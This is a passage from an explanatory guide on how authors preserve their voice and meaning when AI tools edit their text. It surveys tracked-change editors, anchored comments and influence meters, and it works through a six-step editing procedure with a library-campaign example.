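The meetings were long, but the models' context held only the latest 1,024 tokens of each one, or several hundred words. The study therefore didn't test whether the models would follow their instructions when the context also held a long history, as it would in an author's session. The simulated speakers also weren't revising a document, so the study is only weak evidence that a trained model would keep an author's voice through a long edit.

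### Tracked changes and edits to a single passage

Software can also protect a text by letting the author approve the AI's changes, which doesn't require the model to be better at imitation. *TreeWriter* (2026) describes an editor for long documents that shows the original beside the AI's proposed changes and applies them only after the author confirms. The editor also keeps a labelled history of accepted versions, so the author can restore an earlier one. *PaperDebugger* (2025) describes a tool for academic writing in which the author highlights a passage, sees a before-and-after comparison, and accepts or ignores the change.

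Limiting each edit to a selected passage guarantees that the rest of the text stays the same, even after 50 edits. Instructions to the AI can't guarantee this. Anything inside the selection can still change.

In *AnchoredAI*, Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) compared a chat window with comments attached to particular passages. Twenty-two students revised essays with each tool in eight-minute sessions. For small edits to grammar, word choice and style, they changed 22.5% of the essay with chat and 6.8% with comments. They pasted in an average of 199 words at a time with chat and 35 with comments. One student described pasting in the whole revised essay from the chat and thinking, "yeah that looks good to me".

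The comments also made students feel more in control. But for larger edits to structure and argument, the two methods changed similar amounts of text. The students were revising sample essays written by other people, so the experiment can't show whether comments protect a writer's own voice.

### Showing the AI's influence

Another approach is to show authors how much of the AI's text appears in theirs. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, first tested how to measure this. They had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and do two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analytical task, and a list of key points and a structure for the creative task.

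They compared each response with the suggestion on shared words, sentence structure, meaning, and positive or negative tone. The measure of shared words divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. If a suggestion contains 60 distinct words, a response contains 80 and they share 20, the score is 20 ÷ 120, or 0.17.

People who wrote without AI still shared some words with the suggestion because they were discussing the same story. On the analytical task, their word overlap averaged 0.104, compared with 0.128 for people who saw the complete answer, whose structure and tone also moved towards the suggestion. On the creative task, only tone clearly moved towards it. This may be a reason to ask an assistant for points instead of finished prose, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the suggestion's form from the effect of the task.

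Welzel and Vincent built an editor with bars that rise and fall as a draft becomes more or less like the AI text the writer has consulted. Only four students tried it. One noticed a bar jump after pasting some text, and another tried to lower the bars. A third decided from the display that they could rely on the AI more.

The bars might make a writer more aware of copying, but they measure how far the text is from the AI's, not how close it is to what the author would write. The campaigner could lower the bars by substituting synonyms they would never use. If the campaigner adopted the proposal to open three days a week but put it in their own words, the measure of shared words might hardly change.

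### A procedure for a long session

Since each method leaves gaps, an author can combine them with the habits of a careful editor:

1. Save the draft, and write a short statement of intent before asking for any help. Keep both outside the chat.
2. Start a style sheet, and add to it whenever an unwanted change comes back.
3. Fix the level of edit for each request, including which passages the assistant may change.
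4. Restate the style sheet and the level of edit at intervals, and always before a long revision. Name any rule the assistant has broken.
5. Have the assistant or the software show each change, and accept or reject them separately.
6. Compare the result with the saved draft, for both voice and meaning. Carry the approved version forward, but keep the original.

Suppose the library campaigner has already produced a poster and a press release in one session. They now want to cut this 60-word paragraph to 50 words for a leaflet:

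> I'm asking the council to get a price for the roof before it votes. I'm not asking for a new library. We've waited eight months, and till there's a figure I don't think anyone can say the place costs too much. Maybe it does, but I'd want to see the sums, same as I would for a new boiler.

Their statement of intent says, "Get a price before the vote. Admit that the library might turn out to be too expensive." The style sheet says, "till, not until" and "contractions throughout". The campaigner restates both rules and asks for a medium edit, with no new claims. The assistant returns:

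> I'm asking the council to price the roof repair before it votes, not to build a new library. We've waited eight months, and until there is a figure, no one can say the library costs too much. Residents deserve to see the calculations.

The assistant repeated the rules correctly before it started and broke them anyway. The campaigner goes through the changes:

| Change | Decision |
|---|---|
| "get a price for the roof" to "price the roof repair" | Accept, as it is shorter and means the same |
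| "till there's" to "until there is" | Reject, as it breaks both rules on the style sheet |
| "I don't think anyone can say" to "no one can say" | Reject, as it turns an opinion into a fact |
| "the place" to "the library" | Reject, as nothing was wrong with it |
| "Maybe it does" removed | Reject, as the statement of intent requires it |
| Last sentence replaced | Restore the original, but cut the boiler to save space |

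The result is exactly 50 words:

> I'm asking the council to price the roof repair before it votes, not to build a new library. We've waited eight months, and till there's a figure I don't think anyone can say the place costs too much. Maybe it does, but I'd want to see the sums.

The campaigner, or a simple program, can then count some markers:

| Marker | Saved draft | Assistant's version | Final version |
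|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Contractions per 1,000 words | 100 | 68 | 120 |
| First-person pronouns | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| First-person pronouns per 1,000 words | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| Uses of "till" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average words per sentence | 12 | 11 | 10 |

This text is so short that the counts are only a reason to reread it. Sentence length doesn't show a change in voice here, because the assistant's sentences are about as long as the campaigner's.

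The counts can't replace the check on meaning. If the campaigner had restored everything except "Maybe it does", the paragraph would still contain all six contractions and all five pronouns, but the campaigner would no longer be admitting that the library might cost too much. Authors should therefore compare claims one at a time, especially numbers and the words around them. Kaliutau gives the example of "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true value is 1.49 percent, that change makes a reasonable statement false.

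### The evidence for each step

Nobody has tested the six steps together, and some rest mainly on what editors have found useful.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Save the draft and state the intent | Editorial practice. Researchers have used opinions recorded in advance to detect shifts, but haven't tested whether a statement of intent keeps a text faithful. |
| Keep a style sheet | Editorial practice, with indirect support from simulations in which models kept to a character better when they had a written description. |
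| Fix the level of edit | Editorial practice, and experiments in which narrower requests usually changed texts less. |
| Restate the rules | Experiments in which reminders slowed persona drift, especially when they named specific faults. These involved simulated characters, not authors' texts. |
| Show each change | Editorial practice, and one small experiment with comments attached to passages. |
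| Compare with the saved draft | Measurements of how losses build up over repeated revisions. No trial has tested the comparison itself. |

An author who goes by feel instead of taking the last step could easily miss a gradual change. When Baumler and colleagues compared people's ratings of how well a text captured their style with the text's measured similarity to their own writing, the correlation was only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The similarity measure also has faults.

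### What the methods cost

Checking changes takes effort. The students who worked with attached comments rated the mental demand at 81 out of 100 on average, compared with 52 for chat, and several said they had to think about whether they wanted each change. That thinking is the purpose of checking, but it offsets some of the effort that AI saves. Saving the draft and glancing at the changes is probably enough for a two-line email, while all six steps are worth doing for a letter to a newspaper or a chapter of a memoir.

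An assistant that asks about every comma will annoy its user, who may start approving everything to get through the questions, so it needs to limit its questions, as editors do. Zhang and colleagues recommend letting writers decide when to request suggestions, although they didn't compare this with offering them unprompted.

Samples can also expose private information. The campaigner's old letters may name neighbours, and a nurse's may mention patients, none of whom agreed to have their information shared with an AI company. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to ask permission, collect as little as possible and let people delete both the samples and any style profile made from them. Authors can reduce the risk by removing names and sharing only a few pieces, since extra samples seem to add little.

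Another risk is that other people could misuse a successful imitation. Gupta and Ishihara studied imitation because of its potential for fraud, such as a message that seems to come from a relative or a manager. A model trained on someone's complete works could produce more convincing fakes than one working from a few samples. The novelists in the fine-tuning study had no say in whether researchers trained models on their books, and Dhillon calls consent the central ethical issue. An author who pays for such a model should find out who else can use it and whether they can have it deleted.
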